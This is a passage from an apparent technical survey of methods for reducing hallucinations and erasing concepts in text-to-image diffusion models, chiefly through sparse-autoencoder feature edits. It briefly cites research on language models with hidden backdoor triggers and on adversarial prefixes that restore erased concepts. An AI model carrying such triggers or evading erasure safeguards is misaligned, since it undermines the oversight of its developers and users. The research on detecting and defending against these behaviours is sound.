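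Two precautions help explain why so little else changed. Tian and colleagues first discard any feature that is also active for a list of concepts they want to keep. They then apply the edit only if the prompt seems to contain a target, which they judge by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the prompt's vectors. Otherwise, the model receives the original vectors, so the image is unchanged.

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses features to guide retraining. The method adjusts the model's weights so that the features for the unwanted concept become inactive and the other features behave as before, and then discards the autoencoder. A classifier recognised Snoopy in 94.8% of the original model's pictures and in none of the retrained model's, while its accuracy on other concepts stayed at about 94%. For Van Gogh's style, recognition fell from 95.0% to 13.7%. These results suggest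 that the researchers found relevant features, but don't show what editing those features during generation would achieve.

### Nudity that the prompt didn't mention

The closest thing to a measurement of unrequested content comes from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts. According to Tian and colleagues, these prompts contain no inappropriate words, but Stable Diffusion tends to produce explicit images from them. Some may imply nudity, but none is supposed to request it openly.

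In the table, software called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its edited versions.

| Method | Detections before | Detections after |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja) | 743 | 18 |
| Interpret then Deactivate (Tian and colleagues) | 743 | 18 |
| Retrained weights (Jiang and colleagues) | 582 | 6 |
| Six features set to zero, three body parts only (Jiang and colleagues) | 530 | 7 |

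Cassano and colleagues followed the same procedure as Cywiński and Deja and reduced the number of detections to 9. All of these reductions exceed 97%, and most of them come from editing features alone.

These reductions are in the number of body parts NudeNet detects, not in a hallucination rate. One picture can contain several body parts. The original model's pictures produced 743 detections, so at most 16% of them contained any. About half of the 743 were armpits, bellies or feet, so a person in a swimsuit could add several to the total. An edit could lower the count by removing nudity, but also by covering more of people who were already clothed or by drawing fewer people. The original model's total also varies between papers, from 582 to 743, even with the same prompts and confidence threshold.

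Total detections can also fall while detections in one category rise. With Tian and colleagues' edit, detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 0, while detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 10.

Jiang and colleagues zeroed small groups of features to test whether each group controls one body part. Zeroing two features associated with armpits cut armpit detections from 115 to 21, and zeroing three associated with breasts cut breast detections from 283 to 7. They describe this as attribute-specific control, but zeroing the breast features also cut armpit detections from 115 to 38 and belly detections from 132 to 52. Either the features overlap or the edit puts more clothes on people, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

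The size of the reduction also depends on how the features are edited. *EraseSAE* (2026) tested several kinds of edit on the video generator HunyuanVideo. Subtracting the target features left a nudity rate of 51.3, compared with 7.1 for the full method, which uses an autoencoder with separate branches for the concept and its context. Setting every activation in the affected region to zero lowered the rate to 6.6 but damaged the rest of the scene.

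Cywiński and Deja report one result that is in the form of a hallucination rate, and it's much less encouraging. They tried to remove inappropriate content in general from the I2P pictures, including violence, hate and self-harm, and had another detector judge each picture. The share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%, and for hate, harassment and violence it rose slightly. They attribute this to the autoencoder learning features for visible things, such as a cat's ears or whiskers, and none for harassment. By the same reasoning, a feature edit could plausibly target a rider, but not the whole category of things the user didn't ask for.

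### Default genders and extra fingers

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) addresses default attributes with SAE Debias, a method that uses sparse features to build a gender direction for each profession and suppresses that direction during generation. The paper reports that this substantially reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and in SDXL while preserving image quality.

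Whether more gender-balanced images are an improvement depends on what they are compared with. More balanced pictures of pilots, for example, would be further from the actual workforce. The method also needs testing on prompts that specify a gender. After the edit, "a female surgeon" should still produce a woman, and "a male nurse" should still produce a man.

No known study has tested whether editing sparse-autoencoder features reduces structural errors. Sobieski and colleagues' correction for malformed hands didn't target a feature. Fu and colleagues' method of counting fingers would make a direct test straightforward.

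### Hallucinations in speech and in descriptions of images

Outside image generation, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to reduce hallucination itself. A speech recogniser hallucinates when it detects speech in a recording that contains none. *AudioSAE* (2026) steered 100 features and reduced such false positives from 37% to 11%, averaged over three collections of non-speech audio. On real speech, the share of wrong words rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering severely impaired speech recognition.

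Image generation lacks this kind of evidence. The experiment measures whether the model outputs nothing when no one is speaking and whether it still works when someone is. The equivalent for images would be to measure whether the model leaves out riders that the prompt didn't request and still draws those it did.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) chooses features with a classifier that separates hallucinated output from sound output. One version of its edit divides the features that indicate hallucination by a constant and multiplies those that indicate sound output by the same constant. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also compares features on hallucinated and faithful output, in models that answer questions about images. *SAVE* selects features using yes-or-no questions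 about whether an object is present, and reports that strengthening these features reduces mentions of absent objects.

A text-to-image version could compare unrequested riders with requested ones, rather than comparing pictures with and without riders. It might find no difference. Speech recognisers and vision-language models can correct an error by making better use of the sound or picture they receive, but the prompt "a horse" contains no further information about riders.

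### When the user wanted the rider

Concept erasure counts a missing object as a success even when the user requested it, whereas hallucination reduction counts that as an error. Unlearning accuracy is measured on prompts for the erased concept, so SAEmnesia's 94.7% is roughly a 94.7% omission rate for someone who wanted a dog. Erasure is the right goal for a company that never wants its model to draw a certain cartoon character, but an edit to remove unrequested riders should leave requested ones alone.

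Suppose a researcher turns down the rider features and generates 200 images from prompts that don't call for a rider and 200 from prompts that do. The numbers below are invented.

| Prompts | Riders before | Riders after | Change in riders | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider not requested | 80 | 30 | −62.5% | 80 | 30 |
| Rider requested | 190 | 120 | −37% | 10 | 80 |
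| Both | 270 | 150 | −44% | 90 | 110 |

The edit prevents 50 errors but causes 70, so the total rises from 90 to 110. It is somewhat selective, since it removes a larger share of the unrequested riders than of the requested ones. Reporting only the first row would show a 62.5% reduction in hallucinated riders and leave out the errors the edit causes.

Whether the edit is worth having depends on what people ask for. If a share w of prompts request a rider, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the error rate changes by

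−0.25 · (1 − w) + 0.35 · w

The edit reduces errors only when w is below about 42%. It would help a user who mostly wants pictures of horses in fields, but not an illustrator of Westerns.

One improvement would be to check the prompt first and skip the edit if it requests a rider. Tian and colleagues already use a similar check, but theirs applies the edit when the prompt contains the target. Reversing it would protect explicit requests, but the edit could still remove riders from prompts such as "the finish of the Kentucky Derby", which imply them without mentioning them.

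Adversarial prompts also matter more for erasure than for reducing hallucination, because people may try to get around an erasure edit. When Cassano and colleagues used software to find prefixes that would bring back erased objects, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.5%. Hallucinated content, such as a rider the user doesn't want, appears without an attack, so a method could fail this test and still be useful against hallucination.

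### A test with paired seeds

The invented example shows why a claim of reduction needs both rows. It also needs pairs of images made with the same prompt, seed and settings, so that only the edit can explain any difference between them.

Totals alone can be misleading here. Riders might fall from 80 to 30 because 52 disappear and 2 appear in pictures that had none. They might also fall from 80 to 30 because all 80 disappear and 30 new ones appear elsewhere. The first edit mostly does what it should, while the second is rearranging the pictures. If b is the number of pairs in which a rider disappears and c is the number in which one appears, a standard statistic for paired data is

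z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The first case gives 6.8 and the second 4.8. Both are well above 2, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, so the researcher should report b and c as well as the result.

A test of an edit has to include every seed, not only those whose pictures went wrong. Suppose 80 of 200 seeds (40%) give an unrequested rider, and the edit changes each picture so much that it might as well have come from a new seed. About 32 of the 80 pictures that had riders will still have one, which looks like a 60% reduction, almost as good as the 62.5% in the table. But the edit will also have put riders into about 48 of the 120 pictures that had none, so the overall rate will still be 40%.

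A fair version would go as follows:

1. Write three sets of prompts: some that neither state nor imply a rider, some that request one, and some that only imply one.
2. Choose the features, the strength and the denoising steps on separate prompts, then leave them fixed. In their steering benchmark, Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each case using the same score that they reported. They say so openly, but it measures what the method could achieve with ideal settings.
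3. For each prompt and seed, generate an unedited picture, an edited one, and a control in which an equally strong edit changes unrelated features.
4. Have judges who don't know which version they are looking at record whether there is a rider, whether the picture is too damaged to judge, and whether anything else has appeared that the prompt didn't call for. An edit that replaces the rider with a dog hasn't solved the problem.
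5. Report the counts for each set of prompts separately, including the damaged pictures.

The edit passes if it removes clearly more unrequested riders than the control does and keeps the loss of requested or implied riders within a preset limit. That limit should depend on the number of images, because even if none of 200 requested riders disappeared, the true loss rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

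With 200 images for each set of prompts and three versions of each image, the whole test needs 1,800 pictures.

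## Why do feature edits damage images or miss their target?

An edit meant to remove an unrequested rider from a horse may leave the rider in place, or remove the rider but leave a grey smear on the horse's back. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues report both kinds of failure. Their sparse autoencoders located objects well, but turning down an object's features often ruined the picture. The researchers recommend using the features to locate an object and a different method to remove it.

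### Too weak or too strong

In the main example, which tests removing a horse from Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, weak edits with both SAeUron and SAEmnesia left at least part of the horse visible, and strong edits caused severe artifacts.

The size of the multipliers helps explain the damage. SAeUron uses a multiplier of −25 for horses. Suppose a horse feature has an activation of 1 at some position, which is also its average when a horse is present. Ablation lowers the feature to 0, while a multiplier of −25 lowers it to −25, so it moves the network's activation 26 times as far as ablation does. SAeUron also edits 25 features for this concept. If all 25 were active at that position, with directions at right angles to one another, the total shift would be 26 × √25 = 130 times what one feature normally contributes.

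Such strong edits may be necessary partly because SAeUron edits both runs of classifier-free guidance, which probably cancels some of the effect. But this can't fully explain the damage, because it also appears in SDXL-Turbo, which runs without guidance.

### Activations the model never produces

A feature edit can damage an image by making activations out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any that the unedited model produces. The layers after the edit never received such activations in training and may not turn them into a sensible picture.

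To measure the problem, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture for each of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas, recorded the activations where the autoencoder detected the object, and then repeated the runs with the edit. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, Surkov and colleagues' autoencoder for SDXL-Turbo, and G-SAE, which was designed for language models and also learns from concept labels. The first two columns show how much fell outside the unedited distribution at each method's median multiplier. The last column shows how often the edited pictures had artifacts.

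| Autoencoder | Individual values outside | Vector lengths outside | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL-Turbo autoencoder | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

The unedited vectors mostly had lengths of around 100, while some of the edited ones reached about 1,000.

The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B checked the pictures for large blank patches that didn't match the rest of the image, almost uniform colour, and faint silhouettes on a flat background. It flagged such artifacts in only 2% of unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL-Turbo.

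Eighteen annotators checked 150 images, and by majority vote 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images had artifacts, compared with none of the unedited ones. The vision-language model found artifacts in 39.5% and 10% of the same images, respectively, so the rates in the table may understate the damage.

Image damage also makes some erasure results less impressive. When SAEmnesia suppressed nudity with a single feature, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 47, but the vision-language model found artifacts in 98% of the edited pictures. The count could have fallen partly because the pictures were damaged, since even a blank picture contains no detectable body parts.

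The table is weaker evidence that out-of-distribution activations cause the artifacts. Almost all of G-SAE's vectors had abnormal lengths, yet it had the lowest artifact rate of the four. The unedited distribution also comes from only 20 pictures, so some "abnormal" values might appear in a larger sample. A better test is to remove the object using only activations the model produced itself.

### Patch embedding replacement

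Cassano and colleagues propose such a method, called patch embedding replacement, or PER. A patch embedding is the activation at one image position. At each denoising step, the software does the following:

1. It runs the network as far as the chosen layer and encodes the activation at every position.
2. It marks each position where at least one of the object's features is more active than its average.
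3. It extends the marked area by one position in every direction, a margin called padding.
4. For each marked position p, it picks an unmarked position q at random and copies the activation from there, so that x′(p) = x(q).
5. It runs the rest of the network on the result.

In an image of a horse in a field, the method fills the horse's positions with activations from the grass and sky. If the object's features mark the whole image, it uses random noise instead. The method has no multiplier to tune and works with existing autoencoders.

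The averages below combine the three UnlearnCanvas scores, except for SDXL-Turbo, which has only two.

| Autoencoder | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, PER | Average score, steering | Average score, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.29% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.51% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.94% | 95.33% |
| SDXL-Turbo autoencoder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 49.74% | 50.24% |

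PER's best average, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia's 91.51%, the best earlier result for removing objects with a sparse autoencoder. But the two results use different autoencoders as well as different removal methods. With the same autoencoder, PER adds about 2 points for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, 5.4 for G-SAE and 0.5 for SDXL-Turbo.

PER's large improvement is in picture quality. Twenty-six people compared pairs of pictures from SAEmnesia with and without PER. They preferred the PER picture in 75% of 1,183 judgments and the steering picture in 4%, and rated both as bad in 20%. PER also did less harm to pictures of objects that were supposed to stay. With SAeUron, it improved the FID for those pictures from 50.6 to 34.9.

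The SDXL-Turbo result is less impressive than its artifact rate suggests, because PER removed the target in only 14.4% of cases. Many of the clean pictures probably still showed the object. Results also varied by object. With SAeUron, PER reduced the artifact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute the variation to how well each autoencoder detects the object.

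PER depends heavily on the padding. Without the padding, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy fell from 85.4% to 49.1%, because information about an object spreads to positions where its features aren't noticeably active. This spread may also explain why copying from the nearest unmarked position worked less well than copying from a random one.

Each copied vector is normal on its own but may not fit its new surroundings. For example, activations for grass could end up in the middle of a sofa. This mismatch may be one reason PER's artifact rates of 8% to 22.5% are still far above those of the unedited models.

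### Could replacement remove a sixth finger?

PER is designed to remove an object and leave background in its place. Cassano and colleagues tested it on whole objects and on nudity, which are different kinds of targets from a sixth finger.

In an image of a six-fingered hand, a feature for fingers would mark all six fingers, so PER would remove all six. The error is the number of fingers, and the extra one may look exactly like the others. A feature for malformed hands, if the generator has one, would probably mark the whole hand. Replacing the hand with background would leave the image with an omission instead of a structural hallucination.

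PER would be too coarse even if someone pointed out which finger to remove. The edited layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 × 16 positions, so each one covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 picture. A finger might be only one or two positions wide, and the padding would overwrite parts of the fingers beside it. The method would be most likely to work on an extra finger at the edge of the hand, well apart from the others. Removing one from the middle would leave a gap, and the remaining fingers would have to move.

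Steering may also fail to arrange an object's parts correctly. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that feature edits sometimes brought back an object's parts and textures but not the whole object.

The detection half of PER could still be useful for hands. If a feature reliably marked malformed hands, the software could redraw only the marked area or restart the run with another seed. HEaD+ restarts in this way when it predicts that an object will be missing.

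### Damage from the reconstruction

An autoencoder can damage a picture before anyone edits a feature. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of SDXL-Turbo's text encoders, then tried to remove the clock from the model's picture for "A melting clock on top of a table". Gradually turning down the clock feature removed the clock, but the picture was already distorted when they replaced the text vectors with the autoencoder's reconstruction and changed nothing else.

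The distortion occurred even when the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. At 0.95, the reconstruction error is still at least 31% of the original vector's length, because √(1 − 0.95²) is about 0.31.

Mansi and colleagues then tried a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction separating prompts that contain a concept from prompts that don't. If d is that direction, with length 1, the edit is

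x′ = x − s · (x · d) · d

where s sets the strength. At s = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at s = 1 the edit removes everything along d. The clock disappeared more cleanly, and the picture changed more smoothly with the strength.

This is a fair criticism of replacing activations with reconstructions, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's clock direction was worse than the probe's. The probe's edit keeps the rest of the original vector. An autoencoder edit can do the same by adding back the reconstruction error, as Cywiński and Deja do, so that a zero-strength edit leaves the picture unchanged. A fairer test would subtract each direction from the original vectors and use many prompts. The probe requires labelled examples of each concept, whereas an ordinary autoencoder learns thousands of features without labels.

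### One concept spread over many features

Feature splitting makes it easy to miss part of the target and harder to find the right settings. For SAeUron, Cassano and colleagues count 7 possible multipliers and up to 30 features, or up to 210 combinations to test for each object.

SAEmnesia uses one feature per concept and needs only seven tests. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040 after labelled training. The edits could also be weaker, with an average multiplier of −6.6 instead of −21.25.

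Gathering a concept into one feature makes the edit simpler but evidently doesn't prevent artifacts, since SAEmnesia still produced them in about half of its pictures. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that scaling from 70 concepts to a realistic vocabulary of 20,000 or more could be difficult. For a new concept, they suggest choosing the existing feature with the highest score, which brings back the risk that the concept is split across several features.

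### Features shared by wanted and unwanted content

One feature may also represent several concepts. In SAeUron, a feature shared by cats and dogs was the most active at 10 denoising steps, so an edit against cats could easily affect dogs. The main version of SAEmnesia had the same overlap at 10 steps, while a version trained from scratch had it at 3. SAEmnesia doesn't penalize overlap between two objects, but Cassano and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for pairs of similar objects.

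Jiang and colleagues try to select features that the target concept doesn't share with other concepts. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, and keep a feature only if it scores high on the prompts with the target and not on the others. For cats, this should exclude a feature for fur, which images of dogs also need.

But without checking the prompt, it can't distinguish a requested rider from an unrequested one. PER has the same problem and would replace either rider with background.

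Some side effects may not depend on which feature is edited. Cassano and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and others on language models, in which edits meant to control refusals worsened performance on unrelated tests, whichever features the researchers changed.

### Strength, layer and timing

An edit strength that works for one object may fail for another. SAeUron's multiplier is −5 for frogs but −30 for bears and rabbits, and these settings may not carry over to new models. *RASteer* (2026) reports that after SAeUron's edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Snoopy was still recognisable in 72.5% of pictures, down from 98.3%, and Van Gogh's style in 98.8%, down from 99.6%. *RASteer* introduces a competing method, so its run of SAeUron may not have used the best settings, but having to find them separately for each concept is also a weakness.

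SAEmnesia reduces this problem. When Cassano and colleagues applied the same multiplier to every object, SAEmnesia scored higher than SAeUron across the whole range of multipliers, and its scores varied less.

The choice of layer also matters, and experimenters can test it directly. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) set the contribution of one block of FLUX.1 to zero. The pictures no longer showed the requested hair type, facial expression or season, and the later blocks didn't restore them. This is better evidence for editing that block than finding a feature active there. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models with hidden triggers that make them switch language. The features that best detected the trigger came from different parts of the network than the features that controlled the switch.

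Limiting an edit to certain denoising steps can reduce damage. To reduce artifacts in their published examples, Cassano and colleagues used a mild multiplier of −1 and edited only the last 25 steps. But Tinaz and colleagues found that late edits can't easily rearrange a scene, so they are unlikely to help with a rider.

### Readable features with uninformative effects

A feature can have a clear meaning and still work poorly for steering. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) examined features from SAeUron's autoencoder by searching for images that activate them strongly. They started with an image and repeatedly adjusted its latent representation to raise the feature's activation.

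For feature 9984, the search produced strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The training pictures that activated the feature varied widely in subject but shared this diagonal composition. For feature 10331, the search produced a human figure at two of the three denoising steps examined, and the matching training pictures also showed people.

Adding these features' directions during generation was much less informative. Adding feature 9984 produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal, and adding feature 10331 produced mostly uniform grey-blue images with no clear person.

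The edits may have failed because they were too strong. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added each direction at 500 times the feature's highest recorded activation, because weaker edits had little effect on most features. The grey images could be the same kind of damage that Cassano and colleagues measured. The edits were also meant to provide starting points for the search, and some features responded well, including one that produced a clear picture of flowers at 1,000 times its highest activation.

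These experiments turned the features up, so they don't show whether turning feature 10331 down would remove a rider. Drawing a person may require that feature along with many others. If so, adding it alone would achieve little, but removing it might still prevent a person from appearing.

### Straight edits and curved paths

Steering normally moves an activation in a straight line, which Butt and colleagues argue is often the wrong path. They asked FLUX.1 for five stages of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, using the same starting noise. The activations for the middle stages did not lie on the line between the first and the last. They typically scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it. Steering along the line left the hair straight at first, then suddenly made it curly.

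Their alternative, KANSteer, fits a curve C through all five stages:

x′ = x + C(u + a) − C(u)

Here u is the activation's current position along the curve and a is how far to move it. If the curve is straight, this reduces to ordinary steering. The FID between steered pictures and directly prompted pictures fell from 47.9 to 28.6 for the one-step version of FLUX.1, and from 46.7 to 33.8 for FLUX.1-dev, which takes many steps. The curve still left 47% of the change in the activations unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

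This is a strong case against using one fixed direction for a gradual change, but the experiments did not include a sparse autoencoder. Several of its features, becoming active at different stages, could also follow a curved path. Butt and colleagues describe linearity as a local approximation, so small edits along a straight line may work well even where large ones fail.

The benefit of a curve is less clear for a rider, who is usually either present or absent. But the number of fingers has an order, so a curve running from four through five to six might give a better route back to five. Fitting it would require pictures with each number of fingers, which generators don't draw reliably.

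### Detecting something without controlling it

The earlier two-neuron example shows why a direction that detects something may be the wrong one for changing it. The activation (2.9, 1.2) contained 2 units of horse and 1.5 of rider. The weights (0, 1.25) measured the rider correctly, but the rider's direction was (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting along the measuring weights until the rider reaches zero gives (2.9, 0), which raises the amount of horse from 2 to 2.9.

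A sparse autoencoder avoids this mistake by learning separate weights for measuring a feature and for adding it back. But both sets are trained to reconstruct activations, and training doesn't test how changing a feature affects the output.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied a feature in the language model Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. The feature was a useful warning of hallucination, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe, a difference too small to be statistically clear. But steering the feature had no effect on how well the model judged when to refuse to answer.

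Setting 200 features to zero had a much larger effect than doing the same to random features, but it made the answers worse. On questions about things the model knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. Like Xu and colleagues' mismatched features, the random control shows only that the choice of features matters, so a separate check is needed to tell whether the result is an improvement.

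*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an even wider gap between detection and control. One direction separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but steering along it made a language model fabricate more. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused to answer.

One response is to choose features by what they do to the output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared methods on ten language models and 15 tasks. Activation-based methods were best at detection, and gradient-based methods were best at intervention. Gradients measure how a small internal change would alter the output. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by learning features from the part of the activations that matters for the model's predictions. Its features steered more consistently than those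 of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. An image researcher could likewise rank rider features by how much a small change to each alters the rider and how little it alters the horse.

Steering with sparse autoencoders can work better than ordinary activation steering. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, it reduced false speech more in both versions of the speech recogniser and on every collection of non-speech audio.

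## How do feature edits compare with changes to attention, guidance and training?

Several research teams have tried to reduce hallucination without looking for a feature. Five of their methods change the network's attention, the guidance that steers sampling, the sampling steps, or the training. Unlike most of the feature edits described so far, all five have been tested on hallucination itself. But most of the evidence concerns structural hallucinations, such as extra fingers, in small models that take no prompt.

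### Narrowing or widening attention

In self-attention, image positions exchange information with one another instead of with the words of a prompt. Oorloff, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation*, suspected that this exchange causes trouble early in the run, when the picture is only a few blurry blobs. Self-attention may strengthen a blob that should fade, or weaken one that should have become a finger. Their method, AAM, adds a temperature τ to the usual formula:

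softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) · V

Setting τ = 1 changes nothing. A lower τ concentrates each position's attention on a few others, and a higher τ spreads it more evenly.

No single temperature τ worked for every image, and a value that repaired one hand could make another worse. AAM therefore searches for a good value during generation. An anomaly detector compares the model's current estimate of the clean image with stored features of the training images and scores how unusual it looks. Between about 8% and 40% of the way through generation, AAM adjusts τ up to ten times per step to lower that score. At three points it also replaces the most unusual regions with fresh noise.

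In 1,000 images of each kind, errors fell from 7.8% to 1.1% for simple shapes and from 22.1% to 9.2% for hands. The FID for hands improved from 129.1 to 102.3. About a quarter of that improvement came from the fresh noise, not from the changes to attention. Oorloff and colleagues did not measure diversity separately.

The AAM paper acknowledges that the method is slow but gives no timings. With the paper's 250-step sampler, the search could add up to 800 forward and backward passes through the network. AAM also needs the training images for its detector, and the paper doesn't test it with text prompts.

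### Letting guidance change its target

Classifier guidance, an older relative of classifier-free guidance, uses a separate classifier to push the picture towards a class chosen at the start. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* proposes choosing the class again at every step:

c* = the class c with the highest p(c | xₜ)

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ) − λ√(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(c* | xₜ)

λ sets the strength of the extra term, which pushes a picture stuck between two classes towards whichever is currently more likely. For hands, the classes were the palm and the back of the left and right hands. A blend of the backs of a left and a right hand could have two thumbs, and Dynamic Guidance should push it towards one hand or the other.

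The table gives the percentage reduction in the number of hallucinated images. The variance filter is the one Aithal and colleagues proposed, set to discard 10% of the images.

| Training images | Variance filter | Guidance to a fixed class | Dynamic Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three copies of a single shape | 11.6 | 11.1 | 74.2 |
| At most one of each shape | 17.6 | −1.9 | 73.0 |
| Hands | 9.2 | 17.8 | 45.1 |

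The theory doesn't easily explain the result in the second row. Dynamic Guidance is supposed to work by removing blends between its classes. A repeated square isn't necessarily such a blend, but the reduction was still 73%, so the method may do more than the theory describes.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, hallucinations are too varied to count, so the evaluation used precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Precision rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Some categories also became too common. The time to generate 160 images rose by only 8%, from 351 to 380 seconds, although the classifier must be trained first.

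In the version for text prompts, a language model lists more specific prompts, such as "a cat lying down curled up in a living room" for a cat in a living room. Every five steps during generation, a vision-language model selects the prompt that best fits the partly formed image, and the sampler continues with that prompt.

Eighteen people compared Dynamic Guidance images with ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1 images on ten prompts, nine about animals and one about a boat. They marked 45.3% of the Dynamic Guidance images as hallucinated, compared with 52.7% of the ordinary ones. The share was lower for every participant, but for only seven of the ten prompts. They preferred the Dynamic Guidance image 38.7% of the time and the ordinary one 27.3% of the time.

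The instructions covered missing objects and wrong anatomy, but not additions. One of the more specific versions of "a frog" is "a frog sitting on a lily pad", so the method could give the frog the right number of legs but also add a lily pad that nobody requested.

### Correcting the sampler's steps

Two other methods use only the generator itself. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RODS*, treat each denoising step as a move across unfamiliar ground, where the learned score may point the wrong way. Before each step, the sampler looks at a nearby point x + δ and calculates how sharply the score's strength changes:

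H(x) = ‖∇‖v(x + δ)‖ − ∇‖v(x)‖‖

Here v is the score, and δ is a small shift in the direction that increases the score. If H exceeds a threshold, the sampler next moves from x in the direction it finds at x + δ. The idea comes from robust optimization, which looks for choices that still work when conditions are somewhat worse than expected.

In 900 images of hands, the hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 14.3%. About 46 faulty hands became correct, and the team found no correct hands that became faulty. Generation time rose from 2.71 to 4.82 seconds. Increasing the steps from 40 to 200 instead lowered the rate only to 16.9% and took 13.76 seconds.

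On 1,080 human faces, RODS flagged 29 of the 40 hallucinated images and improved 9 of them. The team reports no visible loss of quality but didn't test text prompts.

The other method is Intrinsic Quenching (IQ), by Sobieski and colleagues. An earlier section described their idea that hallucinated images have too many independent ways to vary, as measured by local intrinsic dimension (LID). IQ changes the score so that the picture moves towards a lower LID:

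s̃(xₜ) = s(xₜ) − λₜ · ∇LID(x̂₀)

Here x̂₀ is the current estimate of the clean image. The sampler applies this correction only in a narrow window near the end of the run. It sets λₜ so that the correction is a fixed fraction of the ordinary update, and it skips images whose LID is already low. Without this skip, almost all the samples in a two-dimensional test collapsed into the centres of their clusters, which removed the variety within each cluster.

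IQ reduced the hallucination rate for hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. Annotators rated IQ's hands among the best versions 68% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary sampling. FID was slightly worse (16.6 instead of 16.3), and one measure of diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.13. When Sobieski and colleagues recalculated diversity using only the correct hands, they found almost no difference between methods, so extra fingers had apparently counted as variety. IQ also reduced errors on a flow-matching model, from 43.8% to 7.8%.

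IQ's cost depends on how many noise samples it uses to estimate LID.

| Setting | Hallucinated hands | Time for hands | Time for SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.3% | 2.8 s | 32 s |
| IQ, 2 noise samples | 13.5% | 3.9 s | 49 s |
| IQ, 8 noise samples | 9.8% | 6.9 s | 81 s |
| IQ, 32 noise samples | 9.0% | 19.0 s | 215 s |

The SDXL column gives only the time. In a separate test of SDXL, using 64 images from the single hand prompt mentioned earlier, IQ lowered the rate from 77.1% to 53.1%, and the better version of RODS lowered it to 67.5%. Annotators saw no loss of quality, but more than half of the hands were still wrong.

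### Training a sharper score

If an overly smooth score causes hallucinations, another option is to train the network to produce a sharper one. Bhosale and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_noise + L_variance + η(t) · average of 1 / (‖J‖² + c)

The first two terms train the network to predict the noise and the variance of each denoising step. J measures how quickly the score changes from one image to a nearby one, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A smooth score has a small J, so it receives a large penalty. The weight η(t) rises towards the end of denoising, when the team expects hallucinations to form.

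Calculating J exactly would take too much computation, so the method approximates it by −1/σ², where σ² is the network's predicted variance. This approximation makes the results harder to interpret, because the penalty acts directly on the predicted variance and can change the score only through layers shared by the variance and score predictions.

The models were trained on images of hands, playing cards and chessboards, among other subjects. Cards and chessboards follow exact rules, so software can check every picture of them. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated images.

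| Images | Type of model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Pixels, no prompt | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Hands | Latent, no prompt | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Hands | Latent, text prompt | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| Playing cards | Pixels, no prompt | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Playing cards | Latent, no prompt | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Chessboards | Pixels, no prompt | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| Chessboards | Latent, no prompt | 11.7 | 9.3 |

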